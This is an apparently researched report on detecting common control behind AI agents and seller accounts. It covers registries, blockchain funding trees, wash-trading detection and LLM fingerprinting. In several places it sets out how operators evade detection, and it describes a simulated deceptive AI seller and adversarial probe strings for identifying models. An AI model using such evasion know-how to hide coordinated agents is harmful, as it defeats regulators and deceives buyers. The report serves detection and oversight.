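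EU rules come closest to recording the agent itself. An investment firm must state in its transaction reports which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which one handled the execution. The firm chooses a code for each algorithm. The code must be unique to that algorithm and stay the same across markets, so a supervisor can follow a firm's algorithm from one exchange to another. However, two firms that rent the same software will give it different codes, so the codes can't reveal a shared developer. An operator that trades through two firms will also have two codes.

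The same reports identify corporate clients by their legal entity identifier, a 20-character code listed in a free public database. The database lists a company's direct and ultimate parents if those parents include the company in their accounts. It is useful for tracing corporate groups but much less useful for finding private individuals behind a company, since a company with no such parent can report that it has none.

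Controls on self-trading also create records of common control. Many exchanges let a firm put a common code on several accounts, so that the exchange cancels an order that would trade against another with the same code. A firm that gives two accounts the same code has declared that they are linked. Where the code is voluntary, an investigator can infer little from its absence. In the United States, the brokers' rule on self-trades requires procedures for related algorithms. A firm can't follow such procedures without knowing which of its algorithms are related, so its regulator can ask for the list.

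Sellers of kitchen scales don't file these reports, and neither do most bidders in advertising auctions or on blockchains. The marketplace often has the best records on these sellers and bidders.

### What marketplaces know about their sellers

An online marketplace may hold a seller's identity document, tax number and bank account details. Two American shops that use the same bank account almost certainly have a financial link, and the marketplace can find it with a single query.

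The law requires some of these checks. The American INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within twelve months. Sellers above $20,000 a year must generally also disclose their name and contact details to buyers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger marketplaces to obtain similar details from every trader and make their best efforts to check them. Buyers can see the trader's name, contact details and company registration number, but not the bank account or identity document. Outside investigators can see only what buyers see, and must rely on the marketplace or a court for the rest.

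Sign-up checks establish who opened an account, but that person may not be its operator. Operators can buy accounts that have already passed the checks or pay people to lend their identities. They may also be able to avoid the mandatory checks by splitting their sales. For example, a firm might run fifty small shops, each under a different person's name, and keep them all below the American thresholds.

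A marketplace may also have no application on file explaining a lawful link between two accounts. Amazon, for example, no longer requires sellers with a business reason to get approval for a second account.

### Identifiers for AI agents

A seller's file seldom mentions the agent that sets the seller's prices, so several researchers have proposed identifiers for agents. In 2024, Alan Chan and others suggested giving running instances of AI systems identifiers that people dealing with them could use to look up relevant information. In 2025, Tobin South and others proposed extending existing login standards so that an agent could present signed proof that a particular user had delegated a task to it.

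In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system in which people register their agents. A user opens an account with a central service, the Provider, through an established login system, then registers each agent and signs a description of it, including its network address and device. The Provider also signs the description and gives the agent an identifier tied to its user and device. When one agent tries to contact another, the Provider checks the rules set by the second agent's user on who may make contact and, if they allow it, supplies a one-time key.

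The system is meant to secure communication between agents, but the Provider's files would also help an investigator, because they would show whether one account had registered the agents of both shop A and shop B. The Provider would not have the contents of the agents' messages, which travel directly between them.

This evidence depends on how reliably the user's identity is checked. Syros and colleagues assume that an outside identity service verifies that each user is human, and that nobody can register an agent in another user's name. Even if both assumptions hold, a firm could still have two employees register one agent each. The system also allows malicious users to register agents under their own identities, since its designers aimed to limit what such agents could do to others.

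Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise them. The paper deals mainly with agents inside organisations, where a company needs to know which of its agents opened a file and on whose authority. That is a separate problem from the investigator's, which is to find out whether the same person controls agents at different companies.

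*Toward Web 4.0* reports that two of the 13 Ethereum standards dealing directly with AI or agents had reached final status, though developers already use many of the drafts. One draft, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves, undergo several kinds of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. Another, ERC-7857, represents an agent as a token that its owner can sell, with its model data encrypted. Verifying or selling an agent in these ways does not require anyone to establish that two agents have different operators.

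### What the ERC-8004 registry shows about ownership

The largest body of data comes from ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Each registered agent is a token in a wallet, and the token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Anyone can register an agent or read the registry.

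| | Ethereum | Base | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 50,985 | 90,145 |
| Share registered in batches | 48.3% | 7.8% | under 0.1% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership | 0.733 | 0.708 | 0.133 |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Share with no link to a description | 53% | 37% | 9% |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 15% | 4% |

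Most registrations don't lead to a working agent. The shares in the last row amount to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The study's abstract describes these services as live, but its detailed count covers services declared in the files, so fewer may respond. Someone counting competitors should start with agents that have traded, since a registration may be only a reserved name.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally wallets share the agents. It runs from 0, when every wallet has the same number, to nearly 1, when one of many wallets has them all. For n wallets that hold x₁, x₂, …, xₙ agents, with mean x̄, the formula is

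G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Suppose four wallets hold 1, 1, 1 and 9 agents. The mean is 3, the absolute differences across all ordered pairs of wallets add up to 48, and the Gini coefficient is G = 48 / (2 × 16 × 3) = 0.5. A reader could wrongly conclude that one owner dominates if the fourth wallet belongs to a platform that registered nine agents for nine customers. In that case, there are twelve owners with one agent each, and the true coefficient is 0.

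Registry data can also make concentrated ownership look equal. If twelve wallets hold one agent each, the Gini coefficient is 0, indicating perfect equality. But if one firm controls nine of those wallets, the true holdings are 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the coefficient should be 0.5. These cases look the same in the registry because it records wallets, not who controls them, and a person can create a new wallet in seconds.

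Platforms make control of agents look more concentrated than it is, because the holder of an agent's token may not run the agent. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 newly registered agents, 14% of that blockchain's total, and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. An analyst who took the first account to be the owner would have wrongly concluded that one operator ran all 6,975. Olas, another platform, kept 605 agents in one contract, although each was linked to a different service.

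It is unclear how much of the concentration is due to platforms. The researchers examined the 50 largest recipients on each blockchain, which together received 48,260 agents. The seven platforms the researchers describe account for 20% of those agents. Some large wallets have no known owner, including one on BNB Smart Chain that received 3,200 agents one at a time.

BNB Smart Chain also shows that low ownership concentration doesn't rule out common control. Its coefficient of 0.133 suggests thousands of small, separate owners, but two templates account for 85.2% of its agents with usable descriptions, and most of the agents advertise trading. This pattern could come from a popular service with many customers or from a few operators who use a new wallet for each agent. The registry doesn't contain the information needed to tell which.

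An investigator can still use the registry to find which wallet held an agent on the day of a suspicious trade and when the agent changed hands. The agent's payments initially go to the owner's wallet, and the owner can redirect them to another wallet only if the holder of that wallet signs to approve it. An investigator can therefore also check whether agents with different names send their earnings to the same wallet.

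### Why an open registry can't count operators

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the underlying difficulty in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the problem its name. He considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. No central authority certifies who is who. A member can test a stranger by setting a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth, or can accept a stranger for whom others vouch. Douceur showed how an attacker could defeat each safeguard:

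- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ⌊ρ⌋ members, meaning ρ rounded down. A firm with 40 times the computing power of a home user can pass as 40 home users.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can use the same machine for each one, and the number of false identities has no limit.
- If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q attackers who are already inside can admit as many false identities as they like.
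- If the honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, an attacker with a single ordinary machine can obtain ⌊c/q⌋ identities, where c is the number of honest members. With 1,000 members and ten vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100.

In the last case, the attacker presents a different identity to each group of ten members, passes the groups' tests one after another, and has each group vouch for the identity it tested. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, false identities are always possible except under the unrealistic assumptions that everyone has nearly equal resources and that members test all identities at the same moment.

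His result concerns admission to a network, so an investigator may still find links later through payments or behavior. The result also doesn't guarantee that a central authority will succeed, because an authority that accepts borrowed identities will certify them.

Proof of personhood, such as an iris scan that lets each human register once, doesn't work for agents. An operator can copy all of an agent's software, memory and keys, so no test of the agent can show that it is the only copy.

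A system could instead scan the person behind each agent and limit people to one agent each. That would forbid the common practice of running several agents, and it would still fail when the operator is a firm. A company with 200 employees could register 200 agents under their names and keep all the profit. An investigator would learn from the scans that 200 people exist, but not how many parties make the agents' decisions.

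### Mandatory deployment records and their costs

The obvious remedy is to require operators to keep and file a record of every agent they deploy in a market. To help detect common control, the record would have to include the operator's legal name, the agent's market identities, its developer and model, who can change the agent's instructions, and the dates of any changes to these details. No existing register contains all of this information.

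Investigators could settle many cases quickly with such a record. Honest firms with several brands would declare them, and investigators could concentrate on the rest. Regulators could measure concentration by operator, as researchers did for the Ethereum auction. A false filing could be an offence in itself, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the hidden link had changed a price. The futures reports show that regulators can run a similar system for accounts in a supervised market.

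The first objection is privacy, because a register that connects a person to every agent they run would reveal their businesses, and perhaps their trading strategies, to anyone with access. The EU court's rulings make a fully public register unlikely in Europe if its entries name individuals. A confidential register would avoid much of this harm, but buyers and rivals couldn't use it, and a thief could still steal all the records at once.

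Registration could also be a heavy burden. The American ownership register met strong resistance even though companies only had to file a single report and keep it current. Agents are much easier to create than companies, and an operator may start and stop hundreds in a day. There would be less paperwork if operators registered only themselves and their market identities, and kept their own logs of individual agents. Exempting operators below a minimum trading volume would spare small users, but larger operators could then avoid registering by splitting their trade among many names.

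The hardest objection to a registration requirement is evasion, because the operators a registry most needs to identify have the most reason to lie. They can register under a friend's name or a foreign company, or not register at all. Supporters can reply that a marketplace or exchange could refuse unregistered agents, which would at least force a dishonest operator to file a false name. An investigator could then question the person named and compare the filing with bank records. Nobody can keep unregistered agents off an open blockchain, so there the requirement would bind mainly those who chose to comply.

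The case for mandatory records is strongest in markets that already have a gatekeeper and where hidden control could do serious damage, such as securities exchanges, large marketplaces and public tenders. The case is weak for a registry that anyone can join under a new name.

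## Linking agents by money, timing and infrastructure

When no record names the operator of shops A and B, an investigator can look for things the two shops share, such as a bank account, a server or the minute at which they change their prices. Each suggests a common operator but can also have an innocent cause. A shared feature is good evidence only if it is much more common among shops with the same operator than among shops with different operators. An investigator who finds A and B on the same server should therefore check how many other shops use it.

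Outsiders can trace money most clearly on blockchains, where anyone can read every payment between wallets. On an ordinary marketplace, they would need bank records or server logs.

### A common first source of funds

On most blockchains, a wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay a small fee for each transaction. A new wallet has none, so somebody usually has to send it some before it can act. Analysts call that sender the wallet's first funder. An operator who opens forty wallets has to fund all forty, and the easiest way is to send the currency from a wallet they already have.

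To build a funding tree, an analyst draws an arrow from each first funder to the wallet it funded. The analyst then follows the arrows back to a starting point, the root, and groups all wallets that share a root. Suppose eight wallets bid in an auction and each has an eighth of the market.

| Wallet | First funder |
|---|---|
| 1 | P |
| 2 | P |
| 3 | Wallet 2 |
| 4 | Q |
| 5 | Q |
| 6 | Q |
| 7 | Wallet 6 |
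| 8 | R |

The tree produces three groups: wallets 1 to 3 under P, wallets 4 to 7 under Q, and wallet 8 alone. If each group is one operator, the Herfindahl index is (3/8)² + (4/8)² + (1/8)² = 0.406, and the operator behind Q has half the market.

The analyst then learns that Q belongs to a public exchange, a company where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. The exchange pays out withdrawals for thousands of customers from Q, so payments from Q no more link wallets 4, 5 and 6 than using the same cash machine links three strangers. The analyst deletes the arrows from Q but keeps wallet 7 with wallet 6, which funded it directly. This leaves five groups, {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6, 7} and {8}. Although no bid has changed, the index falls to 0.25 because the largest suspected operator has been split into separate groups.

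Deleting the arrows doesn't prove that wallets 4 and 5 have different owners, since one customer could have withdrawn money to both. The exchange's records would show whether this happened, and an authority may be able to demand them.

An exchange higher up the tree can cause a larger grouping error. If P's owner also bought its first coins through Q, an analyst who followed every arrow to the end would put seven of the eight wallets in one group. The analyst therefore has to remove exchanges before forming groups. Published lists of exchange wallets help, but they are incomplete. Employers who pay staff in cryptocurrency and platforms that give new users a starting balance create the same trace. Friends who lend each other coins do too, so even the arrow from wallet 6 to wallet 7 could be a loan.

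### The reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses funding trees to study who rates the agents in the ERC-8004 registry. The registry's software stops owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the wallet that submits the rating. An owner can get around the rule by using a new wallet, and a rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent.

The researchers found the first wallet to fund each reviewer, traced it to a root and grouped reviewers with a common root. They also did this across blockchains, so a wallet that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base linked the two. They left out first funders that were smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) because many unrelated people may receive money through the same one. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated each agent's score.

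| | Ethereum | Base | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 3,073 | 76 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 90.6% | 59.2% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 28,592 | 4,310 |
| Share of these agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 86.8% | 77.9% |
| Median change in score where some ratings remained | −11.0 | +0.2 | +9.1 |

Removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain with nothing to base a score on. Where some ratings remained, the removal lowered scores on Ethereum but raised them on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain had often given lower ratings than the others. The trees link reviewers to one another but not to the owners of the agents they rated, so they can't show who wanted the ratings.

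The researchers had no list of reviewers with known owners, so they couldn't measure the rule's false-positive rate. Their evidence for the flags is how the flagged groups behaved. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 88.9% of those ratings gave a score of 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, including 6,295 in a single day. That pace suggests that software wrote them, but a reviewing service with several customers could have been running it. Those 20 reviewers also wrote about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so the result there depends heavily on who their funder is.

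The most striking group is on Base, where 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Eighty independent customers are very unlikely to have done this. The wallets received their first money through a smart contract, and the researchers linked them by tracing the account that operated it. The basic rule excludes smart-contract funders, so this case supports the use of funding links in general more than it supports the flags in the table.

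Exchange wallets could have inflated the flagged shares. The study describes no step for removing them, and excluding smart contracts would not remove them all, because exchanges can also pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets. If many reviewers on Base bought their first coins at one exchange, the rule would flag them all, as it did wallets 4, 5 and 6. The 90.6% is the share of reviewers with a common funding source, but the share with a common operator could be much lower.

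The payment data also raise doubts about the rule. On Base, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment, the same share as among ratings that cited no evidence. The researchers conclude that the citations are worthless because nobody verifies them. Yet they matched 669 of the 770 cited payments to real transactions. The rule left only 57 of the 770 ratings unflagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings cited a real payment. An operator may have paid its own agents, or cited somebody else's payments, to make the ratings look genuine. But some of these reviewers may have been real customers who happened to share a funder.

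### Profits that end up in one place

If the profits of agents A and B reach the same account, somebody probably gains from their joint result, which is part of what common control means. The destination of profits is therefore stronger evidence than the source of a first payment, which may be only a few cents. A hidden operator also has to collect its profit eventually.

Exchanges cause false links here too, because many people send their earnings to an exchange to sell them. So do payment companies and platforms that hold money for others. Of the 669 payments on Base, 668 went to the address of an escrow, which holds a client's money until an agent has done the work and then pays the agent. An analyst who mistook this address for an operator's might conclude that one operator earned almost everything. The analyst has to compare the addresses that the escrow pays instead. None of these matched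 a wallet that an agent had declared in the registry, so linking the payments to registered agents takes further evidence.

Two shops may also pay the same supplier or lender. The size of the payments helps to distinguish a bill from a transfer of profit. If shops D and E each pay a software company $50 a month, they are probably its customers. If they each send the same person whatever money is left after costs, that person looks more like an owner.

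### Wallets that trade with each other

Some operators trade with themselves to make a market look busy, a practice called wash trading. Their wallets deal mostly with one another, while a genuine trader usually deals with whoever offers the best price. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, used this difference to look for wash trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. Fake trading was cheap there because Polymarket did not check identities or charge trading fees, and it might pay off if the platform one day rewarded active traders with free tokens, as users hoped.

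The researchers collected every trade from November 2022 to October 2025, 29.0 billion shares in all. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the markets in which each wallet closed a position, meaning that it built up a holding and then cut it to 0.5% of its peak or less.
2. Give each wallet a starting score equal to the share of its trading that took place in those markets.
3. Replace each wallet's score with the average of two numbers: its starting score and the mean score of its trading partners, weighted by volume. Repeat until the scores settle.
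4. For each market, choose the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 at which high-scoring wallets trade least with outsiders. If outsiders account for more than 10% of those wallets' trading at every cut-off, flag nothing in that market.
5. Flag each trade in which both wallets reach the cut-off.

The settled scores satisfy

xᵢ = ½ (sᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the final score of wallet i, sᵢ is its starting score and bᵢⱼ is the share of its volume that it traded with wallet j.

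Suppose two wallets only trade the same shares back and forth with each other. Both start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker, which offers to buy and sell all day, may also start at 1, because it sells "yes" shares to some customers and "no" shares to others and its position keeps returning to zero. If the customers trade only with the market maker and hold their shares to the end, they start at 0. The market maker's final score m and the customers' score c then satisfy m = ½(1 + c) and c = ½m, which gives m = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Both are below 0.8, so the algorithm flags only the two wash traders.

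In a market on the 2024 American election in Pennsylvania, two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The five wallets that the algorithm flagged in that market had produced 56.8% of its volume.

Across the site, the algorithm flagged 24.2% of shares traded. With a strict cut-off of 0.99 in every market, it flagged 18.0%. About 14% of wallets had most of their trading flagged. The flagged portion of weekly trading peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, stayed below 5% for most of the following summer and rose to about 20% in early October 2025.

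These percentages measure volume in shares, which can exaggerate the money involved because wash traders can create the most volume with shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In one market on Romania's presidential election, people traded 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the algorithm flagged 98.5% of the volume.

Nobody knows the true owners of these wallets either, and Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers called their figures estimates. But they did compare the flags with information that the algorithm had not used:

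- Direct transfers between wallets and similar display names revealed groups that traded almost entirely among themselves, some with tens of thousands of wallets. The researchers report that the algorithm identified these large groups well.
- High-scoring wallets closed their positions quickly. Among wallets that had closed at least one position, 44% of the high scorers typically did so in under a minute, against 6% of the low scorers.
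- With any fixed cut-off of 0.8 or more, the algorithm flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If it often mistook honest trading for wash trading, it should have flagged some in those earlier months as well.

These checks make the Polymarket flags more credible than the ERC-8004 ones, but we still can't use them to calculate a false-positive rate, and they reveal little about what the algorithm misses. With the settings the researchers chose, the algorithm did not flag trades in which one wallet repeatedly sold shares to groups of three wallets and bought them back. That wallet traded 6.7 million shares in a single market. Across two markets, it traded this way with 1,811 wallets, all created within 18 minutes of each other.

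The algorithm also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 presidential election, because high-scoring wallets traded too much with outsiders at every cut-off. Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, had estimated that wash trading made up around a third of the presidential market (Fortune, 2024). It had compared traders' buy and sell orders, and their holdings with their volume. Because the two methods differ so much and the wallets' owners are unknown, it is unclear which estimate is closer to the truth.

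Other methods also differ in how much they flag. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) looks for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged. When Sirolly and colleagues applied this method to Polymarket, it missed much of the trading that didn't form a closed loop. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) added links between wallets to trading records for digital collectibles and found many more suspected cases. But more flags don't necessarily mean more accuracy. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of novelty cryptocurrencies, further tests found strong evidence of wash trading in only 31% of the cases that initially looked suspicious.

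A flagged group on Polymarket could be several friends who trade with each other to earn rewards, since they would produce the same network as a single operator. The law treats an agreement among friends differently from one person's control of many wallets. The method also requires identities that trade with each other, so it could miss shops A, B and C, which sell kitchen scales to the public and may never have bought anything from one another.

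### Batch registration, shared hosting and timing

A single transaction can register many agents at once. On Ethereum, 446 such transactions created 15,607 of the agents in the ERC-8004 registry, with up to 182 in one batch. Whoever submitted a batch may own all its agents, or may be a platform like Nookplot that registers agents for others. Some owners use a registration program that anyone can call, so two batches from the same program may be otherwise unrelated. The investigator should therefore find out who could control the agents and spend their earnings after registration.

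Shared hosting is harder for outsiders to see. If the agents of A and B connect from the same internet address, they may run on one machine. This is much stronger evidence if the address belongs to a small office than if it belongs to a large cloud company, which may route many customers through one address and reassign it when a customer leaves. Mobile networks and privacy services also put many users behind one address. A shared customer account at the cloud company or a shared administrator password is much better evidence than a shared address, because unrelated firms rarely let each other into their systems.

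Timing can link agents that leave no other trace. If two agents change their prices within the same second every night, one program may be running both. But unrelated agents may also be reacting to the same news, or using pricing software that updates every hour by default. Fast trading is not suspicious in itself. Sirolly and colleagues note that in 2012, two of the largest traders on the prediction market Intrade closed more than half of their positions in the same second they opened them. These traders were profiting lawfully from price differences.

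The data can also make actions look simultaneous. A blockchain records transactions in bundles called blocks, and each Polymarket trade carries the time of its block, so every trade in one block has the same timestamp. In the Ethereum auction, an analyst has to decide how close together two bids must be to count as simultaneous, and that choice can affect which bidders appear linked.

Interruptions may be more useful evidence than routine activity. Suppose the agents of A and B both stop for 43 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon and restart together, while other shops using the same software and cloud service keep running. A failure at the software company or the cloud service would probably have stopped those shops too. One such coincidence is weak evidence, but several would be hard to explain unless A and B share something the other shops don't.

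Operators who expect an investigation can keep each agent's money, machines and schedule separate. Searches for shared traces therefore find careless operators more easily than careful ones, and finding no shared trace does not show that two agents are independent.

### Near-identical listings

Sellers who run several shops often reuse the same text and photographs. Unrelated sellers' listings often match too, because they may all use the manufacturer's description or a template from the same platform. In the ERC-8004 registry, 49,187 agents shared the same sentence about trading. Shared wording is therefore weak evidence of common control. A shared unusual mistake is stronger evidence, such as two listings that give the same wrong weight for a kitchen scale when the manufacturer gives the right one.

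Sellers whose listings are worded differently may still share an operator. In the used-car market that Karten and colleagues simulated, the deceptive operator wrote its listings in five styles: formal, casual, technical, brief and detailed. An analyst who grouped listings by style could have missed the link between two dishonest sellers. Some honest sellers also wrote in a detailed style, so the analyst could have grouped an honest seller with a dishonest one.

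That simulation may not be a good test of whether buyers can recognise one operator behind many names, because buyers saw at most five randomly chosen listings at a time, with the sellers' names disguised. They could bid on one car or pass. The researchers gave the operator 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the twelve sellers, and either showed or hid the sellers' ratings. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 24 runs for each model they used as a buyer.

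The researchers also gave buyers extra instructions that listed the usual price range for each level of quality, warned that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. These instructions reduced the operator's share of revenue by roughly 30% when it ran six of the sellers. The researchers then trained a small model to buy more carefully. They report that its "Sybil detection rate" rose from 88% to 92%, and that it bought from the deceptive sellers 11% of the time.

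Despite its name, this rate doesn't show that buyers could tell which sellers belonged together. Buyers could only bid or pass, and the researchers never asked them to group the sellers. All nine of the operator's identities sold poor cars at prices meant for better ones, and their ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while those of honest sellers stayed nearly perfect. A buyer could avoid all nine by judging each listing separately, and would have done just as well against nine unconnected dishonest sellers.

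A test of whether buyers can tell which sellers have the same owner would need some dishonest sellers who worked alone and an operator who sold some good cars through its identities. The buyers would name the sellers they thought had the same owner, and the researchers could count how many pairs they linked correctly and how many by mistake.

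## Telling a shared model or supplier from a shared operator

Two shops may use similar wording in their listings and change their prices together because their agents run on the same developer's model. To allow for this, an investigator has to find out which model each agent uses and how similarly agents with different operators behave when they run on that model.

### How an outsider can identify the model behind an agent

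Fingerprinting means identifying a model from its own characteristics. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes it from watermarking, in which someone deliberately builds a mark into a model or its outputs. The best fingerprints come from a model's internal numbers, which an outsider investigating a shop can't see. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), fingerprints based on outputs alone are less reliable because outputs vary by chance.

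The work is easiest when the investigator can question the agent, for example because shop A's agent also answers customers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of AI agents used in cyberattacks, describes two methods. LLMmap sends eight set questions, and a trained classifier identifies the model version from the answers. TRAP checks for one model by adding to a question a string of characters chosen to make that model likely to give a certain answer.

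Often the investigator can only watch the agents. *Say Shibboleth* cites a classifier that distinguished the models of five vendors with 97% accuracy from text alone, largely by their choice of words. The classifier identifies the vendor but not the model version, and it may not work as well on shop listings, which can be short or edited by a person. Other researchers used the actions and timings that a website recorded to identify which of 14 models a browsing agent was using. A marketplace could do the same with agents that log in to change prices.

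An agent can also be identified by its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. *Say Shibboleth* presents a service whose requirements draw out evidence of a visiting agent's model, and tests how the agent carries out tasks to recognise its harness. A shared harness would be strong evidence of a link between two shops if one operator wrote it for its own use, but weak evidence if it is widely used.

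An investigator may only need to know whether A and B run on the same model, not which model it is. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests this by comparing two samples. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from both systems, measures how much the two sets differ, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that needs a local copy of the suspected model. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the unknown system and typically 100 from the copy, then finds where the unknown system's words rank in the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

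| Method | Access it needs | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Set questions (LLMmap) | Put questions to the agent and read the answers | The operator's instructions change or block the answers |
| Text classifier | Samples of the agent's writing, and of known models' writing | A required style, or human editing |
| Browsing fingerprint | A website's log of actions and timings | A new harness or a slow connection |
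| Two-sample test | Many answers from both agents to the same prompts, with the same settings | Different hidden instructions |
| Rank test | Answers from the agent, and a local copy of the suspected model with its probabilities | Hidden instructions that the copy lacks |

Hidden instructions are the main difficulty. Suppose A's operator asks for short, formal answers and B's asks for long, friendly ones. A two-sample test would find a clear difference even if both agents ran on the same model, so a difference doesn't show that the models differ. If the test finds no difference, the samples may just have been too small.

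Operators can also train a model further before they use it, which changes its answers. Two recent methods try to recognise the original model anyway. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question slightly and compares how the two models' answers change. It reports better results than earlier methods that need no training. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts that make a model choose consistently between pairs of words. The method was tested on five base models and about 700 suspects, and the threshold for a match was set using models known to be unrelated. An investigator should also check the threshold on unrelated agents, to see how often it matches them by mistake.

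Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Lee (2026) collected data for *Who Leads and Who Collects* on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a provider had changed a model in between. Testing A and B at the same time is therefore safer than comparing one of them with an old sample.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose four models have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the agents in a market. The chance that two agents with different operators run on the same model is

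0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

Suppose also that two agents with the same operator match 90% of the time. A match is then 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 times as likely for a pair with a common operator as for a pair without one, so it triples the odds of common control. If 3% of all pairs have a common operator, a match raises the odds from 3:97 to 9:97, and only about 8.5% of matching pairs would have a common operator.

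A match on a rare model is stronger evidence of a shared operator than a match on a common one. If operators with several agents choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, a match on a model with market share s multiplies the odds of a shared operator by 0.9/s.

| Model's market share | Odds multiplied by | Probability of common control, from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.25 | 6.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 8.5% |
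| 20% | 4.5 | 12.2% |
| 10% | 9 | 21.8% |

More accurate fingerprinting would add little. If each identification is right 97% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the other three models, the average multiplier is about 2.9, compared with 3 for perfect identification. A match is weak evidence of a shared operator because each model has so many unrelated users.

On the same figures, finding that A and B run on different models would cut the probability from 3% to about 0.4%. But this assumes that linked agents match 90% of the time, and an operator who wants to hide can put each agent on a different model. If the agents of such operators matched no more often than unrelated agents do, an investigator would learn nothing from either a match or a mismatch.

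### How closely agents on one model bid

An investigator who knows that A and B share a model still needs to know how much similarity to expect from the shared model alone. The most direct evidence comes from the bidding experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used sixty agents running on twenty models. The agents bid on invented orders, and the highest bidder won and paid its bid. They played 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

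Each order had six visible features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The researchers used three methods to measure residual correlation, the similarity between agents that remains after removing what these features explain. The weakest method used two of the features, and a stronger one used all six. The strictest also allowed the features to interact and tested its predictions on rounds that had not been used to fit it. At a temperature of 0.3, the residual correlation between agents on the same model was +0.110 with the weakest method, +0.059 with the stronger one and +0.053 with the strictest. About half of the correlation measured by the weakest method therefore came from agents responding in the same way to information it had left out.

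With the strictest method, the results at the five temperatures were:

| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The much-quoted figure of +0.053 comes from temperature 0.3, the only one of the five settings whose interval excludes zero. The evidence that the effect shrinks as temperature rises is stronger. When the researchers shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's results, a decline this steep appeared with a probability of 0.002. The effect shrinks because a higher temperature adds separate random variation to each agent's bids, which obscures what they have in common.

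Many operators probably leave the temperature at its default. Lee reports that this was 1.0 at all four providers he used, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 models accepted no other value. At that temperature, the strictest method found no sign that agents on the same model bid alike.

Even at 0.3, the effect would be too small to see in a single pair of agents. Over 200 rounds, two independent bidders will show a correlation of at least 0.14, positive or negative, by chance about one time in 20. Detecting a true correlation of 0.053 even half the time would take about 1,400 shared rounds. The effect also varied between developers, so an investigator can't assume the overall figure applies to the model in question.

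A strong residual correlation between A and B would therefore need an explanation other than a shared model. However, the agents on each model in this experiment had different instructions, so two shop owners who buy the same ready-made agent and never change its settings might bid much more alike than any pair tested here.

### Why different models can still agree

Results from forecasting are very different. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which became 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

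Spiro suggests that the models agree because their developers use much of the same training data and similar training methods and designs. Xu and colleagues add that forecasting should differ from bidding because a forecasting question has a right answer, which all competent models move towards. An auction has no single right bid, so each model's own strategy has more influence.

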